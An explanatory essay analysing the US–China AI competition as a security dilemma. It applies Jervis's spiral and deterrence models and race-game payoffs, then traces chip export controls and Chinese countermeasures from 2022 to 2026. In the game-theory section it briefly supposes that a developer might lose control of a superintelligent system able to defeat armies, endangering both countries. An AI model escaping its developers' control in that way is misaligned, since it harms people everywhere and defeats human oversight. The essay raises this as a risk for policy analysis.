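# The US–China AI rivalry as a security dilemma

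## What a security dilemma is and when it becomes a spiral

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and their competition over it has become part of a wider strategic rivalry. One explanation for that rivalry is what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which the measures one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, whatever either intends. The other state responds with measures of its own, and two governments that wanted only to protect themselves can end up as enemies. The competing explanation is that at least one of them wants more than safety, which gives its rival good reason to be afraid.

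American controls on chip exports are an example of how such a dilemma can begin. Advanced chips supply compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. When the US government restricted sales of these chips to China in October 2022, officials said they meant to hold back China's military, as Kot (2025) recounts in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*. Beijing sees such measures as an effort to contain China's AI development and preserve American hegemony, according to Xiao (2025) in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. If China now builds a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off, its officials may want only a reliable supply, but Washington will face a rival whose military it can no longer slow down, and will have a reason to restrict something else.

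The political scientist John Herz named the idea in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He started from anarchy, which in this literature means only that no authority stands above the states. He argued that, even without greed, groups with nobody to protect them gather power because they fear attack. This makes their neighbours less secure, so the neighbours prepare for the worst.

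Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. A householder can bar the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states have few measures like that. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that strong could also seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. Germans had good reason to fear it, even if nobody in London was planning an attack.

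### Attack, defence and telling them apart

In Jervis's account, the danger of a security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than protecting one's own. Relative cost also matters. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of offence, a state can answer its neighbour's build-up with a smaller one, the neighbour's next step will be smaller again, and the race dies down. If attack is cheaper, each side has to match or outdo the other. In a crisis, both may also have a reason to strike first, because waiting means absorbing a blow that could decide the war.

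The other variable is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell defensive or civilian uses of a capability from offensive or military ones. A state that relies on forts frightens its neighbours very little because it cannot invade with them, and the neighbours get some warning if it starts to build heavy tanks and mobile artillery. Most cases are less clear. Jervis judged that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield, even though anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive.

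Jervis combined the two variables into four worlds. In the first and most dangerous, attack has the advantage and nobody can tell an aggressor's weapons from a defender's, so peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have the same reasons to move early. In the second, defence has the advantage but the weapons still look alike. The dilemma persists in a milder form, and Jervis thought this was the most common condition in history. In the third, attack has the advantage but the weapons can be told apart, which can remove the dilemma, though aggression remains possible. In the fourth, defence has the advantage and the weapons can be told apart, so states are about as safe as they can be under anarchy.

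Leaders' beliefs about these variables can matter more than the facts. In 1914 trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage, but European governments expected a short, decisive war and rushed to mobilise. Jervis thought they could have been in the safest of the four worlds if they had understood their own weapons.

AI looks close to the worst case for telling offence from defence, because the same chips and models can serve a hospital or an army. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead. Whether AI favours the attacker is less clear. Some analysts fear that it could help to invent biological weapons or find an enemy's missile submarines. The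 political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite for the opposing view, expects countermeasures that even a very advanced AI would struggle to overcome. But a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack.

Jervis was writing about weapons, and his concept may not fit AI as well because AI is a general-purpose technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI has so many uses. A security dilemma can still arise without an arms race in the strict sense, since it requires only that one side's gain makes the other less safe. But a government may also want AI for economic growth or prestige, which makes its motives harder to infer from what it builds.

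### Two models and their opposite advice

A security dilemma can worsen into a spiral when each side mistakes the other's precautions for hostility and responds to them. Jervis described this process in a chapter of his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* and contrasted it with the logic of deterrence. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on the chapter, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, present the two side by side.

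In the spiral model, a state punishes its rival, expecting it to behave better. The rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first state decides it was too gentle and punishes harder, until two governments with only minor differences are in a serious confrontation. In the deterrence model, a state makes a concession to calm its rival, but the rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When the state finally stands firm, the rival mistakes its warning for a bluff and goes too far.

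Spirals can start among people who are sure of their own good intentions. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate hearing that any nation which saw the NATO treaty as directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Jervis quotes the exchange to show how leaders who believe that their arms threaten no peaceful state, and that everyone knows this, conclude that anyone who objects must be planning aggression. He is equally clear about the opposite mistake, which British leaders made in the 1930s when, with the origins of the First World War in mind, they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

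Policymakers can struggle to choose between the spiral and deterrence models because both can explain the same events. If Washington tightened its chip controls and Beijing responded by restricting a material that American industry needs, an official who holds the spiral model would see a frightened government hitting back, and would ease the controls or at least stop adding to them. An official who holds the deterrence model would see a government testing how much pressure Washington can stand, and would add more controls. Neither could prove the other wrong from this event alone. Testing either policy is also risky, because punishing a frightened state or conceding to an aggressive one does harm before it yields any evidence.

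Which model applies depends on the rival. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, firmness is safest against a state that knows its aims go beyond those it declares. Such a state assumes that others know this too, so it treats any concession as a sign of weakness. Firmness is riskier against a state that believes its claims are legitimate, even if they are not. It also matters whether a concession would add to the rival's power to take more. Conceding advanced chips probably would, so an American official has some reason to hesitate over them even if China wants only security.

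A peaceful state would like to reassure its rival by acting in a way that shows its aims are limited. Such an act is more credible when an aggressive state would lose a lot by taking it, but the same act can leave a peaceful state vulnerable. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when outsiders can tell offence from defence and neither has the advantage. When defence has the advantage, even aggressive states adopt defensive forces, so having them proves little and only large concessions reveal benign motives.

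### A race with numbers

The stakes of an AI race are highest over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as capable people, and superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all mental work. A simple game with invented payoffs shows when two states will race to build such systems even though both would rather go slowly. Each state chooses to race or hold back without knowing the other's choice.

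Suppose each side gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Let q be the chance that the other side holds back. A state can then expect 4q from restraint and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, from racing, so restraint is better only if q exceeds 2/3. At even odds, it expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races. Its rival may make the same calculation, leaving each side with 2 instead of the 4 it would get from mutual restraint. Jervis called this kind of game a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together but lose it if one of them runs after a rabbit.

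Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. Being exploited has a payoff of 0 here. If that payoff were 1, restraint would be the better choice once q passed 1/2. Planners can also fail to consider the best outcome. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo on railways near the Persian–Afghan border, whose author compared a British line, a Russian line and both, and recommended that Britain build without mentioning the possibility that neither country would.

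Racing alone might be worth 5 to a government that believes in decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder overpower its rivals. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has claimed that superintelligence would provide such a lead. Racing is then worth 2 + 3q and holding back is worth 4q, so racing is better at every value of q. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and get 2, although both would get 4 if they both held back. Reassurance no longer helps, because each side would race even if it were certain that the other would hold back.

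Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, dispute that ordering of the payoffs. They accept for the sake of argument that winning the race would give a decisive advantage, but argue that it would also bring serious risks. A rival would have reason to attack the project before it was complete, the developer could lose control of a system able to defeat whole armies, and whoever did control it would hold enormous power at home. They conclude that informed governments should prefer mutual restraint to winning, which makes the game a Stag Hunt again. In this game, their disagreement with the advocates of racing is over whether racing alone is worth more or less than 4.

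Loss of control can also be modelled as a danger of haste. If racing alone is still worth 5 but racing together falls to −1, assuming that two hurried programmes are likely to end in disaster, then racing is worth 6q − 1 and restraint is the better choice when q is below 1/2. The game is now Chicken, in which each side most wants to avoid a collision and hopes that the other will swerve. A government does better to hold back if it expects its rival to race, and to race if it expects restraint. Each therefore has an incentive to convince the other that nothing will stop its own programme.

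That last case gives a payoff of 0 to the state that holds back while its rival races. This leaves out the harm to that state if the rival loses control of its AI, since an AI that its makers could not control would endanger people in both countries.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, includes the shared danger in its model. Two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk mitigation. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c.

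Suppose the country that comes first in AI gets a prize worth A and the other gets B. Their chances of coming first are equal if both accelerate or both hold back, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c. When the rival holds back, accelerating raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. If c is smaller than this gain, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual racing, because once the rival has accelerated, a country loses c whatever it does, and holding back only lowers its chance of coming first.

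The same rule changes the advice in the invented game. If we subtract 3 from the decisive-advantage payoffs in every outcome where anyone races, the payoff for racing together is still −1, as in Chicken, but restraint is now the better choice when q is above 1/2 instead of below it.

| Payoff to one side | Stag Hunt | Decisive advantage | Disaster only if both race | Disaster harms both if either races |
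|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Restraint pays if q is | above 2/3 | never | below 1/2 | above 1/2 |

The shared version is more plausible for loss of control, and under it reassurance is again worth attempting if the danger is large enough. If the shared harm is below 1, racing remains the better choice whatever the rival does.

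Abraham and colleagues also model the race over many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Restraint can then survive even when the first-mover prize outweighs the shared harm, provided that AGI is probably some way off and steady development brings greater benefits in the meantime than haste. Agreements that rest on the threat of retaliation also need verification, since a country cannot punish a breach it cannot detect. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, likewise finds that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

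The RAND model assumes that both countries judge the benefits and dangers identically, an assumption that Abraham and colleagues list among its limitations. The model can therefore explain why two well-informed states might race, but it cannot represent the misreading that drives a spiral.

### Three tests

Evidence can help determine whether the AI rivalry has the elements a spiral needs, even though nobody can tell from a government's speeches how it truly values each possible outcome.

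1. Do both sides mainly want security? If either would go on pushing once it felt safe, the deterrence model fits better, and reassurance may only encourage it. The test is awkward to apply because governments can stretch the word. Jervis quotes a French spokesman who in 1930 counted the world's respect and the country's economic interests as part of its security. A government that believes only a permanent lead in AI can keep it safe poses the same difficulty: its motive may be defensive, but no rival can be secure on those terms.

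2. Is each side misreading the other's defensive steps? Rivalry can feed on itself without any mistake. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts that misperception fuels, and set apart the tragic spirals that come from security competition itself. The remedies differ. Better information might correct a misreading, but it would have done little for Germans who already knew what the British navy could do to their trade.

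3. Does each side's action cause the other's, so that it would have been smaller otherwise? Sequence alone proves little. If Beijing would have spent just as much on chips for the sake of economic growth, the spending is no link in a spiral, even if it came a week after new American controls. Better evidence would be a change in the size or speed of an existing plan after the rival moved. Officials' own explanations count for less, since a foreign threat is a convenient argument for money that they already wanted to spend.

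## American chip controls and Chinese responses since October 2022

Export controls require a government licence before listed goods, software or services may go to certain countries or users. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that issues these rules, began to require licences for selling advanced AI chips to China. It also tried to stop China from making its own by requiring American companies to get a licence before equipping any factory in China that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (a smaller number means denser circuits). BIS would normally refuse the licence if the factory had a Chinese owner. Americans also needed a licence to work for such a factory.

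The stated reasons for the controls were mainly military. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) states that China used these chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses. The controls covered the whole country because of military-civil fusion, China's policy of integrating civilian and military industry and research. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that Washington did not think it could cut off the military alone. A month before the controls, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had set the broader aim of "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI.

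### Tightening and retaliation, 2022 to 2024

China challenged the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron, citing security risks. That July, days after the Netherlands announced limits on exports of chipmaking machines, China's commerce ministry said exporters of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use, would need licences. The ministry cited national security and denied targeting any particular country.

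BIS tightened its rules on 17 October 2023, mainly because companies had found ways round them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had made two versions for the Chinese market that exchanged data just slowly enough to stay within the limits. Chinese companies could also buy chips through subsidiaries abroad. In September, Huawei had released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor, which the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made on older machines by printing complex patterns in several simpler exposures. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, BIS responded by dropping the limit on data exchange, covering weaker chips and extending the controls to 43 more countries. Three days after the announcement, China said it would require licences for some kinds of graphite, a battery material, again citing national security. Washington was betting that diplomacy could manage what Rhodium Group's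 *All In* called "an intensifying cycle of retribution".

The American and Chinese measures came closest together in December 2024. On 2 December BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips, and more types of chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 companies to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence. BIS wrote that it aimed to impair the production of advanced chips by "destinations or entities of concern". The next day China banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and prohibited sales of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, to the American military. Its commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls. Chinese regulators also began to investigate an acquisition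 Nvidia had made four years earlier. CSIS interpreted these moves as a shift from restraint to active countermeasures.

### The truce and the sale of Nvidia chips

In 2025 the chip controls became part of a wider trade war. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors and weapons. The timing suggests that China was responding to the tariffs, although the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the curbs as retaliation for American technology controls. Later that month Washington stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the earlier rules.

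The administration reversed its decision on Nvidia's H20 chip in July. Phenomenal World (2025) reported that security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep", while some China hawks assumed that the White House wanted concessions in trade talks. Within weeks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip.

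On 29 September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. On 9 October China announced rare-earth rules that covered foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese material, much as American rules cover chips made abroad with American tools. The commerce ministry cited national security and complained about a series of new US restrictions. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month, and each government suspended its latest measure for a year. China also suspended its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, but kept the ban on dual-use sales to the American military.

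In January 2026 Washington loosened its chip controls further. Under a new rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS would consider licences to export the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would deny them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, rated the H200 at almost six times the power of the H20. Sellers had to show that exports would not delay American orders, that an independent American laboratory had tested the chips, and that China would receive no more than half as many as US customers. BIS said the change would secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. Trump had also said that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds.

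The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that opposed the sales, calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

### Measures and countermeasures in 2026

Both governments kept adding restrictions elsewhere despite the truce. In June Washington expanded its list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. On 22 June China banned dual-use exports to ten American companies, including several drone makers and two rare-earth producers. A commerce ministry spokesperson called the ban a response to the list, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). The Chinese government also barred its agencies from buying the products of 46 American companies, as Xinhua's *China urges US to stop wrongdoings of adding Chinese firms* (2026)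 reported.

China announced a broader package of measures on 5 August. It tightened controls on drone parts bound for the United States, opened a security investigation into imported printers and copiers, suspended factory inspections by American certification bodies, and put six American organisations on a countermeasure list. The commerce ministry presented the measures as a response to restrictions by the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, and the Department of Homeland Security. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) reports that the ministry also warned that new American restrictions would bring further countermeasures. The package is good evidence of retaliation, but neither government tied it to AI chips.

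Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported that a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia hardware abroad, which let them use the chips without importing them. The release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had drawn attention to the practice.

On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to gain some of its abilities at a fraction of the cost. Developers do this routinely and it is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks that July. An American official told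 Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. Distillation becomes more attractive when chips are scarce, so the controls may have encouraged the conduct that Washington later condemned.

BIS announced its rule on rented compute on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. The law firm Morrison Foerster set out the details in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of calculating power, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent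 in China. About 570 chips at the upper performance limit of January's H200 rule would reach that threshold. Linked data centres count together towards it. Operators already serving Chinese customers on that scale had 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

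Two Chinese ministries objected on 17 November to the US rule restricting remote access to advanced semiconductors. The commerce ministry accused Washington of interfering in trade between China and other countries and departing from what the two presidents had agreed. It promised countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way", as quoted in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it unjustifiably suppressed China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

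On 23 November BIS nevertheless added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Most belonged to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based group under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identified another as an Alibaba subsidiary. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips but did not allege that they had, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) noted.

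China does not appear to have taken the threatened countermeasures by early December. On 24 November, a day after the new listings, it instead extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A researcher at a Chinese government institute described this as "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). But the extension was for two months, compared with a year for the previous suspension, so Beijing could soon threaten to restore the ban. The suspension now ends shortly after the 10 January deadline for extending the trade truce.

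The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero gave another reason for restraint. She said officials in Beijing blamed the latest curbs on divisions inside the US administration and so had an incentive to stay close to Trump, whom Xi had just hosted in Shenzhen. She said in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that China needed to stop "this spiral of additional export controls".

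### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Critics have long argued that the controls defeat their own purpose by forcing Chinese companies to buy from Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang is a prominent supporter of this view and has a commercial interest in it. SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, produced a 7-nanometre processor without access to the best chipmaking machines.

Supporters of controls point to how far behind China remains. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute in 2026, estimated that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and expected the gap to reach as much as 17 times by 2027. CFR estimated that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output.

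Controls can make China try harder and still leave it further behind, so both sides could be right. Smuggling complicates the comparison. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. Part of the evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records exporting to China. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they are shipped, so the mismatch suggests a large trade through third countries, although some of those servers are not restricted.

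Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimated how American policy might change the gap between all the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In the looser of its two scenarios, Chinese firms rent American compute through large US cloud companies. In the strict one, Washington enforces its limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each scenario has two versions, which differ in how well China expands its own chip production.

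| US lead in compute | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If American policy has no effect on Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves the United States with a larger lead whether that production grows quickly or slowly. If the critics are right that strict enforcement makes Chinese production grow fast, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, but the lead in 2027 would still be much larger under strict enforcement. That earlier lead would matter a great deal if AI that helps to build its successors gives the front-runner a lasting advantage, and much less if the benefits arrive gradually. Rhodium Group thought a muddled course between the two scenarios most likely, partly because fear of Chinese retaliation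 would keep Washington from committing to strict enforcement.

### Cause and reaction

There is fairly good evidence that China's mineral bans and company blacklists were reactions to American measures. Beijing probably would not have banned gallium sales to the United States on 3 December 2024 without the American rule of the day before, and in June and August 2026 its ministries named the American measures they were answering. The evidence is weaker for the licences of July 2023, since the ministry denied that they had a target. Timing is also imperfect evidence, because a government can prepare a measure long in advance and announce it at a convenient moment.

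Chinese spending on chips is harder to attribute to the controls, because Beijing was pursuing self-sufficiency before October 2022. It set up a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, called for much greater self-sufficiency in core components in its 2015 Made in China 2025 plan, and added a second fund of about 204 billion yuan in 2019. American restrictions on the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei had made the goal more urgent from 2018. The third fund, in 2024, had 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two together. An increase of that size after the controls is the kind of evidence the test requires, but the second fund was also larger than the first, and nobody can say how large the third would have been if Chinese companies could still have bought whatever they wanted.

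China's cool response to the H20 also suggests that its pursuit of self-reliance is more than a reaction to the rules in force at the time. If Beijing wanted only good chips, it should have welcomed the offer. But Washington had banned the H20 only three months before allowing it again, and a government that has lost access once has reason to distrust the seller. Such distrust also fits a security dilemma. If so, loosening controls would do little to slow Chinese chipmaking unless Beijing believed the loosening would last.

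When the United States tightened its chip controls in 2023 and 2024, it was mostly closing gaps that chip companies and smugglers had found. The rule of November 2026 followed the discovery that a leading Chinese developer was renting Nvidia chips abroad, and the Megaspeed listings followed an American scandal over Huang's relationship with one of the group's executives. Chinese progress and evasion gave Washington reasons to tighten the controls, but there is little sign that China's mineral curbs did. The curbs helped bring about a truce in October 2025, which looks more like successful deterrence than a spiral.

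Both governments have also used export controls to bargain. If American officials had thought every H20 or H200 a serious danger, they would have had little reason to allow their sale to China in return for a share of the revenue or easier trade talks. This suggests that money and leverage matter alongside security, which makes the rivalry harder to explain as a pure security dilemma. Bargaining also gives each side something to lose from escalation. China can still restore its mineral ban, but once it cuts off American buyers, it may have less left to threaten.

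## How each side reads the other's AI intentions

Officials in Washington and Beijing cannot observe what the other government wants AI for, so they infer it from what that government buys, builds and announces. This is hard because AI's civilian and military uses look alike and its capabilities are difficult to measure. Even an exact count of a rival's chips would not show how capable its models are, because better training methods get more out of the same hardware. Anyone with a copy of a finished model can also put it to a new use.

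Progress in AI may make the problem worse. Alan Hickey, a geopolitics analyst at OpenAI whose framework Kot describes, argues that a highly capable model is harder for outsiders to classify because it switches easily between kinds of tasks.

### From named buyers to a whole country

Kot's Oxford thesis starts from the observation that technology alone cannot explain which countries see each other as threats. Washington has worried much less about Taiwan's long dominance in advanced chips than about China's more recent progress. Kot therefore argues that how easily a country can distinguish civilian from military uses of another's technology depends partly on how the other country is organised. Private firms may have to hand over what they know if their government can pressure them, and civilian advances reach the military sooner when civilian and military industry work closely together.

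To test this, Kot followed American export policy towards China since 1949 to see whether the supposed cause came first and led to the effect, a method called process tracing. Kot also collected the Entity List's records since 1997 and used a language model to sort the listings by the reason the US government gave.

In the 1980s the distinction between civilian and military buyers hardly mattered, because Washington wanted a stronger China to counter the Soviet Union and even sold it torpedoes and artillery-locating radar. After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, the United States stopped selling arms to China but still wanted to sell it computers, so officials had to tell civilian buyers from military ones. Rules introduced in 1996 required a licence for computers above a certain power, and set that threshold more than three times as high for civilian buyers in China as for military ones.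 China was then privatising smaller state companies and turning arms makers into commercial businesses, which made the distinction more believable. As late as 2020, about 98% of the $22.6 billion in controlled dual-use exports to China went without a licence.

Under Xi Jinping, China's civilian and military technology became harder to tell apart. The Chinese leadership made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2016 and set up a central commission for it the next year. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese organisations on the US Entity List for supporting China's military rose from 132 to 712. Listing them one at a time began to look futile, since a listed company could reappear under a new name. In October 2022, Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to the whole country. Kot concludes that closer ties between China's state, firms and army helped bring about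 this shift to countrywide controls.

The history is good evidence that American officials reasoned this way. It is weaker evidence that the blurred line between China's civilian and military sectors caused the controls, because hostility could have produced both. During the Korean War, Washington embargoed all trade with China on the assumption that any of it would help the Chinese army, and Kot accepts that critics could explain today's controls in the same way. Settling the question would require comparing two periods of equal hostility, one in which the sectors were easier to tell apart than in the other, and such a pair may not exist. Kot also measures American fear by the strictness of the controls, so it is hard to separate the fear from the policy it is supposed to explain.

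A single case cannot show that other rivalries work the same way, and Kot studied only one side of this one, mainly through English-language sources. It is still unclear whether Beijing can tell American civilian AI from military AI. According to scholarship Kot cites, the defence and commercial industries are more closely joined in the United States than in China. Chinese strategists have studied the American system as a model.

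### The American reading

American officials have generally said that they fear China's army but do not want to hold back its economy. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in November 2022 that the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China", and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said the following April that the controls did not aim to stifle China's modernisation. In November 2026 Yellen's successor, Scott Bessent, still said he wanted to "de-risk" rather than decouple, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

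The military concern has some basis. Kot cites a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, of 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military published in 2020. Of the 273 suppliers the study identified, 61% were private technology companies. But according to official Chinese figures, fewer than 3.5% of relevant civilian firms did military work in 2016. Both findings can be true, because the military may buy much of its AI from private firms while most private firms sell it nothing. A rule that covers the whole country restricts all these firms, whether or not they supply the military.

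That makes it hard to accept that the controls leave China's economy alone, and American statements have not always been limited to the military either. Jake Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead across whole fields of technology. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities in a White House memo of stealing frontier AI on an industrial scale. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. On that view, almost any Chinese progress in AI is a security problem, whoever makes it.

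### The Chinese reading

Chinese officials and scholars tend to describe the controls as containment. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, writes that Washington has broadened its definition of national security and that China sees the result as denying it a legitimate right to technological progress. After the September 2026 summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that fairness between the two countries meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", as quoted in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He did not mention chips, but "unilateral absolute advantage" fairly describes what Sullivan had asked for.

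Beijing also has political fears about AI. Zeng (2025) finds in *ChatGPT as a security threat* that the success of OpenAI's chatbot raised concerns in China about ideology, regime security and falling behind. Beijing responded by regulating generative AI while promoting its own. Its July 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion. Zeng argues that the anxiety spread to the United States when the Chinese company DeepSeek later produced a strong model.

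Zeng's finding makes it harder to say what counts as a defensive motive. A chatbot that talks freely about Tiananmen can threaten the Communist Party's position even if no American official thought of it as a weapon. This is a security dilemma in Herz's sense, but reassurance can hardly ease it, because a promise from Washington about its intentions would not change the chatbot's answers. Anxiety about such chatbots may also give Beijing its own reasons to keep AI under control.

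### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Most of Beijing's published plans are about putting AI to use. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aimed for uptake of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi stressed applications and self-reliance, and called for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software. In October 2025, the party's proposals for the next five-year plan included extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in fields including integrated circuits.

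In the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Lu Chuanying of Tongji University describes an American path centred on ever more capable models and a Chinese one that treats AI as infrastructure to spread through the economy. Lu adds that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. However, an April 2023 Politburo readout called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese phrase for AGI, though it can also mean general-purpose AI.

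The best evidence of a race comes from Chinese companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also named AGI as the company's goal. The smuggling of Nvidia chips and their rental abroad show how badly Chinese firms want compute, but firms need a lot of it to serve users as well as to train better models.

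American companies are spending far more than Chinese ones. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to invest about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026, according to the Financial Times, while Amazon alone told investors to expect about $200 billion. The comparison probably overstates the difference in effort, because building is cheaper in China and the state pays for some data centres. But Chinese developers are still short of computing power. Lin Junyang, who then led the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of their computing resources. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years at 20% or less.

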